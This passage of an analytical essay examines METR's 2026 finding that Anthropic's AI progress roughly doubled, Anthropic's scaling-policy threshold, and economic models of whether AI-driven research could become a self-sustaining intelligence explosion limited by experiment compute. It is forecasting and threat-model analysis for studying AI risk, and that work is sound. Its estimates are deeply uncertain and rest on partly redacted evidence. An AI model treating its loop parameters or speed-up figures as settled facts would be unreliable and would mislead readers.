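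A one-off jump can look like a steeper slope for a while. Suppose scores have been rising by 15 points a year, and just after the break they jump by 6 points and then go on rising at the old rate. An analyst who drew a straight line from the break to the latest model would get these results:

| Time since the break | Total gain | Average gain per year | Apparent speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 13.5 points | 27 points | 1.8x |
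| 1 year | 21 points | 21 points | 1.4x |
| 2 years | 36 points | 18 points | 1.2x |

A jump of this size would account for a speed-up of about 1.4x a year after METR's break point, well short of the 1.9x in METR's main analysis. The difference comes from newer models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a single jump at Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress, could still have explained the public models, but that the unreleased models rule this out. METR also found a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump once it included the unreleased models.

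A jump may still explain part of the rise. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fit the scores well. dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models had the same dates as public ones and scored only 1.6–1.7 points away from them. If these unreleased models are versions of the same underlying models as the public ones, as dprkay suspects, they add little independent evidence about the trend.

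One of them is a model Anthropic calls Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that the company would keep it for internal use. Model 2 scored only 1.5 AECI points above the company's previous best, but it did much better on CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. A small gain on a general index can therefore accompany a large gain in the abilities that matter most for research, so the slope of the AECI is only a rough guide to how useful Anthropic's models have become to its researchers.

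### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025. On this account, AI became the main cause later, by October 2026.

That sequence makes sense, because the effect of a burst of hiring or a new technique wears off, while AI assistance grew rapidly during 2026. But several other inputs could also have grown.

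Progress has sped up before without much help from AI. Epoch AI estimated that the growth rate of its public index nearly doubled around April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. METR's baseline period includes much of that faster progress, so the doubling at Anthropic was a further speedup. Something other than AI assistance, such as a new training technique, could have sped up progress again in late 2025.

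Based on Anthropic's records of training compute, METR was confident that the acceleration had not come from faster growth in that compute. Faster growth in experiment compute could still explain part of the acceleration, as Tadepalli argued.

The interviews did not settle the question either. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas because of AI. Another said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it was due to AI. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR "cited no decisive evidence" that AI drove the gain.

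If METR's figures are right, AI has somewhat less than doubled the rate of progress. If the old rate is 1, the present rate is 1.9, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, or 0.72. Adding 0.72 to the old rate gives a speed-up of about 1.7x relative to the past, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derives the same figure from METR's assessment. The other 0.18 would have happened without AI, so the human-only baseline is now 1.18. The progress multiplier for capabilities is therefore 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6.

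These numbers depend on the total speed-up, which is uncertain. If AI accounted for 80% of the increase in Anthropic's rate of progress, a total speed-up of 1.3x would mean a 1.24x speed-up from AI, and a total of 3x would mean 2.6x.

Estimates of labour uplift offer a partial check. An uplift of 1.5–3x best fitted the evidence for the first half of 2026. If labour and experiment compute have equal weights and algorithms contribute between half and two-thirds of progress, that uplift would make capabilities grow only about 1.1–1.5 times as fast. An AI-driven speed-up of 1.7x in October would require a larger uplift, so either AI became much more helpful over the summer or at least one of the estimates is wrong.

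Anthropic's staff did report a much larger uplift by October. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the roughly tenfold uplift that doubling the pace of progress might now require. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and staff estimates have usually been too high.

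METR also found that AI was not yet producing major advances in the core stages of training without human help, though some researchers saw early hints that it might soon do so. To the extent that AI caused the acceleration so far, it has therefore done so mostly by helping people.

### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and could disclose where the redactions mattered. It listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

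The missing estimates of algorithmic progress would help most in determining what caused any speedup. If better software doubled the rate of capability growth, algorithms must have improved about 2.5–3 times as fast as before. Anthropic's internal estimates might show whether they did. Details about bottlenecks would help show whether the pace can continue, and a breakdown by stage of training, which METR did not publish, would show where AI helps most.

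Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was "hard to say exactly". METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

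Mowshowitz reads METR as suggesting that the hidden evidence is stronger than the AECI, which is just the part of the case METR could publish. But secrecy doesn't imply that the evidence is stronger, and METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers know that a group with unusual access found the total evidence persuasive, though its members did not all agree.

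METR's independence had limits too. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and halfway through the review it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to AI companies, which gives evaluators in its position a reason to soften their criticism.

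### Anthropic's factor of two

A doubling has a special meaning for Anthropic, because the company uses it as a warning threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules that set out which safety measures it will take as its models improve. Under the version in force since July 2026, as Cotra describes it, Anthropic crosses the threshold if two conditions hold:

1. It observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
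2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating AI research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

This threshold addresses a gap that METR (2026) found in Anthropic's February risk report. The report focused on whether AI could replace researchers entirely. METR objected in May that AI could accelerate research substantially before it could automate all of it.

Anthropic regards a doubling of the slope as an early warning, not a catastrophe in itself. It is most concerned about a self-reinforcing acceleration that multiplies effective compute by between a thousand and ten billion within a year. If effective compute had been growing 12x a year, doubling the slope would mean growth of 144x a year, still well below that range, while tripling it would mean 1,728x, which is within the range.

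Anthropic wrote in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering models up to 15 July, that AI assistance had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". An unpublished version of the report was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but wrote that exceeding a factor of 2 overall seemed plausible.

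When METR reviewed the report, it calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, so the public wording gave a false impression of precision. Anthropic had some reason for caution, since it believed its central estimate was probably too high, but readers could not have known how close that estimate was to the threshold.

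Anthropic's later statements moved towards METR's view, though not steadily. Mowshowitz reports that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's assessment, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5x. The documentation for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's small models, put it at about 1.7x. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, which American companies file before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold.

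Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met this threshold. METR's central findings support that view, since progress has roughly doubled and AI is probably the main reason. The case is weaker if AI alone must account for the full doubling, because METR's figures imply that AI sped up progress by only about 1.7x. Anthropic's policy also compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, whereas METR's baseline includes a slow stretch. Using a faster baseline would make the measured speedup smaller. However, the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic merely expects, so the company need not wait for several more years of data.

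### Public models and other companies

Public measurements show that AI progress sped up in 2024, but the evidence for a second acceleration in 2026 is less clear. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. In early 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the newer rate at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

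The post attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a model on its own attempts at tasks. Developers had been doing little of this training, so they could increase it very quickly. The post therefore predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. This explanation of the earlier acceleration does not depend on AI systems having contributed to research.

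Later time horizons are too uncertain to show whether growth has sped up again. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra recounts a January prediction that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest, at about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true gain could have been anything from almost nothing to more than tenfold.

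The interval is so wide because METR has too few tasks hard enough for the newest models and had to guess how long people would need for many of the longest ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. A chart of public models could therefore miss a real acceleration or show one that isn't there.

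Data from OpenAI and Google suggest that models do ordinary research work less well than their benchmark scores imply. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of tasks that models can complete inside the two companies with the length implied by benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict.

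Naam's comparison is good evidence that benchmarks overstate how much real research a model can do unaided, but it does not show that progress at these companies has failed to accelerate. A horizon can be 33 times shorter and still grow at the same percentage rate, and a few months of data from one company is not enough to tell whether that rate is higher than it was in 2024. METR's finding also concerns well-specified tasks, while the companies' data come from messier everyday work. Both could be right if models have been improving faster at well-specified tasks than at the rest of research.

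### What forecasters had expected

METR's estimate was higher than several experienced forecasters had expected. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15–1.3x in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. The AI Futures Project had published its latest forecasts less than three months earlier. Even the most aggressive of them gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November 2026.

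Mowshowitz thinks they should not have been surprised, because AI companies had been describing the same trend for months. But outsiders had reasons to discount what companies reported about themselves, including people's record of overestimating how much AI helps them. METR's access made the claim more credible, but it was still hard to check.

The earlier forecasts also give reason to take the lower end of METR's range seriously. If Anthropic's progress had sped up by only 1.3x, with 80% of the increase due to AI, the result would fall within the range Greenblatt expected. Lifland and colleagues nevertheless accepted METR's central figures and looked for mistakes in their own forecasting model. They found several possible mistakes but could not establish which one had made their forecasts wrong.

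## Could the acceleration sustain itself?

An acceleration is self-sustaining if growth would keep speeding up even after a company stopped adding people and chips. AI's contribution is probably still too weak for that, according to a calculation Cunningham and colleagues published in September 2026. It might become strong enough if AI took over AI research completely. Whether it would depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, which nobody has measured well.

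### If AI did all the research

The Jones model relates progress in algorithmic efficiency, A, to research labour, L: Ȧ = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β). While people do the research, L grows only as fast as a company can hire. If AI did all of it, L would grow along with A, even on a fixed number of chips.

Chan and colleagues consider two ways better software could sustain the acceleration. If it halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. If it halves the compute needed for training instead, a company can train a more capable system, which they assume is also worth twice as many researchers. They call this assumption "potentially questionable", because it is unclear how to convert greater capability into a number of researchers.

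In both cases L = k · A, where k is a constant. Putting this into the Jones model gives:

Ȧ = δ · k^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, with the constants collected into c:

g = c · A^(λ−β)

The returns to research effort, r, are λ/β. Every improvement in the algorithms raises the growth rate if r is greater than 1 and lowers it if r is less than 1, so growth keeps accelerating only when r is greater than 1.

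This is the same threshold as in the earlier example of successive generations of AI. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, but the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research. Each doubling therefore comes sooner than the last only if r is above 1.

Full automation could produce a burst of progress even if r were below 1. In an example from Forethought, r is 0.7 and efficiency takes one month to double when AI takes over the research. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, yet efficiency rises about thirtyfold in less than a year. If r were 3, the second doubling would take 19 days and the third 12.

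### How quickly growth would speed up

When A rises by 1%, g rises by (λ−β)%. Since A itself grows at the rate g, the growth rate changes according to:

ġ = (λ−β) · g²

If g starts at g₀, the solution is:

1/g = 1/g₀ − (λ−β) · t

The growth rate is ten times its starting value when 1/g has lost nine-tenths of its starting value, which happens at:

t = 0.9 / ((λ−β) · g₀)

A self-sustaining loop can still take most of a decade to greatly speed up progress. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.2, and efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over the research. That is a continuous growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.1 per year. The growth rate would then take four and a half years to double and about eight years to rise tenfold.

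The wait would be shorter if automation gave research a large initial boost. Such a boost is likely, because a developer's chips could run far more AI researchers than the developer has human employees. Forethought roughly guesses that efficiency would double every one or two months instead of about every six. If automation multiplied g₀ by five, the growth rate would take only 1.6 years to rise another tenfold.

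Chan and colleagues get a similar figure, about 1.5 years, without an initial boost. They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 and assume that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

Their starting pace is 1.7 times that in the eight-year example, but λ − β differs more, at 0.39 instead of 0.1. Their r of about 1.4 is not much above the example's 1.2. The threshold depends on the ratio of λ to β, while the speed depends on λ − β, which can be small or large for the same ratio.

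The λ of 1.40 looks too high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but researchers who work in parallel usually duplicate some of one another's work. With the same r and starting pace but a λ of 0.6, the tenfold rise would take about three years. The estimate of 1.5 years therefore seems too short for a transition without an initial boost, but it could be about right or too long for one with a large boost.

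These figures are not forecasts of the later stages. In the eight-year example, the growth rate becomes infinite after 9.1 years, which is impossible because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and chips can run only so fast. Returns would also worsen as software neared its physical limits. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* includes this effect, so progress in its model eventually slows.

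### Estimating r from past progress

The Jones model implies that when efficiency grows at a steady rate, r equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency triples every year while staff grows 2.5x a year, r is ln 3 / ln 2.5, or about 1.2.

Counting only staff leaves out the chips researchers use. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute gets the other two-thirds of the weight and grows 3.3x a year, as the world's stock of AI chips does, total research effort grows about 3x a year and r falls to 1.0.

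The result depends even more on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table applies the same method to three of the estimates discussed earlier.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | r, counting staff only | r, counting staff and compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x (small models) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3x (the usual estimate, for models up to 2023) | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 10x (Ho's estimate for all of training) | 2.5 | 2.1 |

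Ho's 80% interval for the last row is 2x to 50x a year, which would put r between 0.6 and 3.6 when compute counts as effort. The estimate of r in that row is probably also biased upwards, because it covers years when AI was already doing some of the research. Staff and chip numbers leave out much of that work, so effort grew faster than the calculation assumes.

Other researchers have estimated r field by field. The oldest estimates come from Epoch AI, as reported by Forethought:

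| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. For image recognition, which Forethought considers the most relevant of the five, the 5th to 95th percentile range was 0.8 to 2.4.

In their Forethought report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson adjusted these figures by judgement. They raised r by up to a factor of two for improvements outside the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools, and by perhaps another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency doesn't measure. This gave a range of about 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 for the case where the amount of hardware stays fixed, because researchers may have found better algorithms partly by having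 ever more computing power for experiments. The final range extends both below and above 1, so the acceleration might or might not sustain itself.

Ho and Whitfill (2025) studied image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval was entirely above 1 only for language models (1.1 to 3.2). The intervals for the other two fields were 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7.

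Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in each field. This leaves out useful work from neighbouring fields, which distorts the estimate of r if the number of researchers in those fields grew at a different rate. A broader definition of the field would count people whose work contributed nothing.

Chan and colleagues identify several further problems:

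- Existing estimates for AI use training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends directly on inference efficiency. Nobody knows whether r is the same for both.
- Some of the measured gains may have come from buying chips and not from research, which would make r too high.
- Most estimates neglect post-training and better tools, which would make r too low.
- Economists have tested the model on growth of a few percent a year, not on a workforce that grows many times over within months.

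A gain in capability could also be worth more than the model assumes, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

Most central estimates of r are above 1, but they are weak evidence that the acceleration could sustain itself. A self-sustaining acceleration must, by definition, continue with compute held fixed, and the estimates use data from years when compute grew severalfold. Even if r is above 1, that would not be enough if AI researchers had to wait for chips to run their experiments.

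### While people still do part of the work

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that also applies when AI does only some of the research. They follow an improvement around the feedback loop and multiply three factors:

r × E × K > 1

- r is the returns to research effort, as before.
- E is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- K is the number of points gained per unit of growth in algorithmic efficiency, where one unit is a 2.7-fold increase (one natural logarithm).

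They set r to 1, assuming efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year. For K, they use the historical relationship between training compute and index scores, which gives about 6.5 points per unit, or 4.5 points per doubling. This assumes that better algorithms raise a model's score as much as an equal multiple of compute would. The assumption fails if the benefit of new algorithms depends on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

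With these values, E has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point, for the acceleration to sustain itself. Suppose a company makes its algorithms 1% more efficient. Its next model gains 0.065 points. If each point adds 15% to research effort, effort rises by 1%, and because r is 1, efficiency eventually rises by another 1%. The first improvement has produced a second one of the same size, without any new staff or chips.

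Full automation is a special case of this condition. Chan and colleagues assume that under full automation, 1% more efficiency means 1% more research labour. E × K is then 1, so the condition simplifies to r > 1.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive. The gain would have to apply to the whole research effort, including what experiments contribute, so a 15% gain in coding speed would not be enough.

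### From 15% to 9%

No study has measured E directly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from past gains. In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with Claude Code. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. Anthropic's staff meanwhile reported that AI made them four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives:

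E = ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

This is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. The strength of the loop is the product of the three factors, 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. A 1% improvement therefore leads to a further improvement of only about 0.56%.

The calculation mixes figures for two models, the fourfold gain that staff reported for Mythos Preview and the 16 points for Opus 4.8. A larger problem is that it treats a gain in labour as a gain in total research effort. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and use it to show that even a generous estimate falls short.

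A more realistic estimate must account for compute. Using Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 on labour, Kwa calculates that a 2.83x labour uplift would multiply overall research productivity by 1.77. The next table shows the strength of the loop for two values of r, with the same weight applied to the staff's estimate.

| Assumed gain in research effort over 16 points | Gain per point | Loop strength if r = 1 | Loop strength if r = 2.1 |
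|---|---|---|---|
| 4x (staff's estimate, counted in full) | 9% | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| 2.1x (staff's estimate, adjusted for compute) | 5% | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| 1.8x (Kwa's uplift, adjusted for compute) | 4% | 0.23 | 0.49 |

The loop sustains itself only in the top right cell, where both inputs are probably too high. But the conclusion depends a lot on r, since doubling r lowers the threshold from 15% to about 8% per point.

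Index scores alone can't show which value of r is right. Scores would rise by about 15 points a year if efficiency grew 10x a year and training compute stayed flat, or if efficiency grew 3x and training compute 3.3x. Both scenarios match Epoch AI's estimate for the period after April 2024, so telling them apart requires knowing the training compute of recent models, which developers mostly don't disclose.

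Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating E from what companies spend on running AI for research. Older studies of how training and running compute can replace each other imply that one more index point is worth as much as 15–30% more AI workers. Multiplying that percentage by the AI workers' share of the research budget gives E. If AI workers took a fifth of the budget, E would be 3–6%. For E to reach 15%, they would have to take about half of the budget if an index point is worth 30% more workers, and essentially all of it if a point is worth 15% more.

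No company has published this share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, but it did not give the starting level, so the resulting share is unknown. The exchange rate of 15–30% is also uncertain, because it comes from two studies that used different tasks and models.

### What has changed since September

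METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled does not by itself mean that the loop has crossed the threshold. E measures how much research effort rises per point, not how many points a company gains per year. If scores rise faster, research effort must also rise faster for E to stay the same.

The gains reported by Anthropic's staff have also risen since the 9% estimate, from 4x in March to 12x in October. Taken at face value, the polls imply that labour uplift tripled in seven months. With a weight of 0.55 on labour, that is a 1.8-fold increase in research effort. If Anthropic was gaining 29 points a year, as in METR's chart, E was about 4% over those months. At the earlier pace of 15 points a year, it would have been about 7%.

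Both figures are below 15%, but they rest on two polls that asked different questions and on Anthropic's internal index, which isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

An average can also hide a recent rise. Suppose that each of the first 8 of the 16 points added 3% to research effort. For the total gain to be fourfold, each of the last 8 must have added over 14%, close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think that E is probably increasing, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. One reason to expect an increase is that as AI does more research tasks, improving it affects more of the research. Chan and colleagues also expect newer systems to be approaching the threshold.

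Some evidence suggests that the gains will run out before then. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers have already worked hard to optimise. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% speed-up, and their returns diminished much more slowly.

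This result matters for a second feedback loop, which the three-factor condition leaves out. Better software makes AI researchers cheaper to run, so a company can afford more of them even if they become no more capable. In principle, this second loop could sustain the acceleration when the main one is too weak to do so, but it adds little if the extra AI researchers soon stop finding anything new.

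Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly take the fruit they can reach, after which sending in more pickers achieves very little. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a forum post about their idea, argues that experiments over the next year or two are therefore likely to show diminishing returns, whether or not full automation would. Today's agents get stuck on the parts of the research process they can't do. A system that could do the whole process might not get stuck, so the NanoGPT result is better evidence about today's research loop than about a fully automated one.

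### Twice as fast without being self-sustaining

A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still make capabilities grow much faster. Let s be the strength of the loop, meaning the product of the three factors. If staff and chips alone would produce one unit of progress, that unit improves AI's help with research, which leads to another s units. Those lead to s² more, and so on. When s is below 1, the total is finite:

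1 + s + s² + s³ + … = 1/(1 − s)

The same multiplier applies to growth rates. If the three factors stay constant, AI's contribution to the growth of effective compute is eventually s times total growth, G. The rest is the human-only baseline, G₀, so:

G = G₀ + s · G, and therefore G = G₀ / (1 − s)

At s = 0.5, capabilities grow twice as fast as they would with people alone, as long as companies keep adding staff and chips at the old rate. The values of s calculated above with r = 1 range from 0.23 to 0.56, which would eventually make growth 1.3 to 2.3 times as fast. METR's figures imply a progress multiplier of about 1.6 for Anthropic's capabilities, which corresponds to an s of about 0.4. This falls within the calculated range, but the match is only suggestive because AI's help has been changing quickly and part of the current speed-up may be a one-off gain.

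Suppose human investment alone would make effective compute grow 12x a year, and a loop with s = 0.5 has doubled the exponential growth rate, so compute grows 144x a year. If the company then stops adding people and chips, and λ and β are both 1, the growth rate falls by about three-quarters within a year and keeps falling. If s were above 1, the growth rate would keep rising even without added investment.

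In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) defines a similar quantity and calls it a reproduction number, epidemiologists' term for how many people each infected person infects. Burtsev concludes that rapid growth doesn't prove this number exceeds 1, and that the number can exceed 1 without rapid growth.

Faster progress in AI capabilities is not enough to show that the acceleration can sustain itself, because a new technique can speed up progress without making the next one easier to find. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and the apparent cause was the introduction of reasoning models.

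Acceleration can also sustain itself without rapid growth, because a loop that has only just passed the threshold strengthens slowly. With the λ of 0.6 and β of 0.5 used earlier, the growth rate would rise by only about 12% in the first year after full automation, which would be too small a change to detect given the uncertainty in an estimate like METR's.

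## Does computing power for experiments cap the speed-up?

AI could give a developer far more research labour, but not more chips for testing ideas. Once AI had made every experiment as informative as possible, extra researchers would just wait for chips. Ideas also get harder to find, so each advance would need more experiments than the last, and progress on a fixed number of chips would slow. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines this objection and considers it the best argument against a software intelligence explosion.

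Developers already spend far more on working out what to train than on the final training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, only 9.6% of it on the final training runs of released models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest paid for experiments, but also for producing training data and training models that the companies never released. These percentages are shares of spending, not of calculations, and experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, for example when jobs fail.

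### The substitution function

Under the Cobb-Douglas formula used so far, enough extra labour could speed up algorithmic progress by any amount. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function is more general:

algorithmic progress multiplier = [a · u^ρ + (1 − a) · c^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

As before, u is the labour uplift, c is experiment compute as a multiple of its baseline, and a is the weight on labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, now describes how easily labour and compute replace each other. (In Kwa's model it described coding and other work.)

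At σ = 1, the function is Cobb-Douglas. Above 1, labour can replace compute, and a large enough workforce could make progress with hardly any experiments. Below 1, ρ is negative, so u^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and if compute stays at its baseline, the multiplier can never exceed (1 − a)^(1/ρ).

For example, Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that σ was about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which makes ρ about −0.43. With equal weights, a tenfold labour uplift gives (0.5 × 0.37 + 0.5)^(−2.33), or 2.4, and an infinite uplift gives 0.5^(−2.33), or 5. If AI research worked like manufacturing, no number of AI researchers, however capable, could make algorithms improve more than about five times as fast.

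The next table shows how many times faster algorithms would improve for other values of σ if the weights are equal and experiment compute stays at its baseline.

| σ | 10x labour | 100x labour | 1,000x labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.7 | 2.4x | 3.7x | 4.5x | 5x |
| 0.83 | 2.8x | 6.0x | 10x | 32x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | 32x | no maximum |
| 2.58 | 4.6x | 35x | 330x | no maximum |

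σ makes little difference when uplifts are small. A threefold uplift, at the top of the likely range for early 2026, makes algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast if σ is 0.5 and 1.7 times as fast if σ is 1. σ becomes decisive only when AI does most of the research.

The need for experiment compute also changes the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration. The earlier condition under full automation, that the returns to research effort, r, exceed 1, ignored this need. If 1% more labour adds only s% to total research effort, the condition becomes r × s > 1. At σ = 1, s always equals the weight on labour, so with equal weights on labour and compute, r must exceed 2. At σ = 0.83, the threshold for r starts at 2, then rises to 2.6 once labour has grown tenfold and 5 once it has grown a thousandfold. The acceleration would therefore stop sustaining itself well before progress reached its maximum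 speed.

Few estimates of r are that high. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that giving compute a weight of two-thirds would divide each estimate by three, which would put them all below 1.

### Inferring σ from what companies buy

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Their method assumes that a company buys the mix of staff and compute that produces a given amount of research most cheaply. When the relative price of the two changes, the company's response then reveals σ:

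ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. Suppose compute halves in price while wages stay the same. If σ is 2.58, the company buys six times as much compute per employee, so its spending on compute triples relative to its spending on wages. If σ is 0.5, it buys only 1.4 times as much per employee, and its relative spending on compute falls by about 30%.

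Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from four companies: DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, yet it took a growing share of spending. From these data they estimated a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would mean AI labour could readily replace compute.

The second version of the analysis counts experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that a useful experiment must be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training runs, so the number of experiments a company can run depends on its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimate of σ then falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers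 achieve nothing without more experiments.

The answer reverses because training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. If compute halves in price while the largest runs grow fivefold, an experiment at 1% of their size costs 2.5 times as much. In this version, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, but companies still devoted a growing share of spending to them, as buyers do when they have no good substitute.

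Both estimates rest on poor data. For research compute, Whitfill and Wu used a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. They acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong if the ratio varied. The reported split is also hard to interpret, because Epoch AI does not know how OpenAI distinguished "research" from "training", and final runs account for only about $500 million of the $3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on training.

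The first result also depends heavily on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. Because that is below 1, there would be a maximum speed, though a high one, at roughly 300x. The second result stayed near or below zero in every check. Neither version is clearly right. The first uses better data, but if it were correct, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate.

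A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called these findings "inconclusive". Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that a shortage of experiment compute could hold back progress, but leaves this constraint out of its model.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is some evidence against the lowest values of σ. Its figures imply that AI has made the company's capabilities grow about 1.6 times as fast as people alone would have. If algorithms used to contribute between half and two-thirds of progress, they must now be improving 1.9–2.2 times as fast. At σ = 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited labour could at most double their pace, and at σ = 0 labour alone could not speed them up at all. A very low σ could still be right if METR overestimated AI's contribution or if Anthropic's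 experiment compute also grew unusually fast.

### Could AI get more from the same chips?

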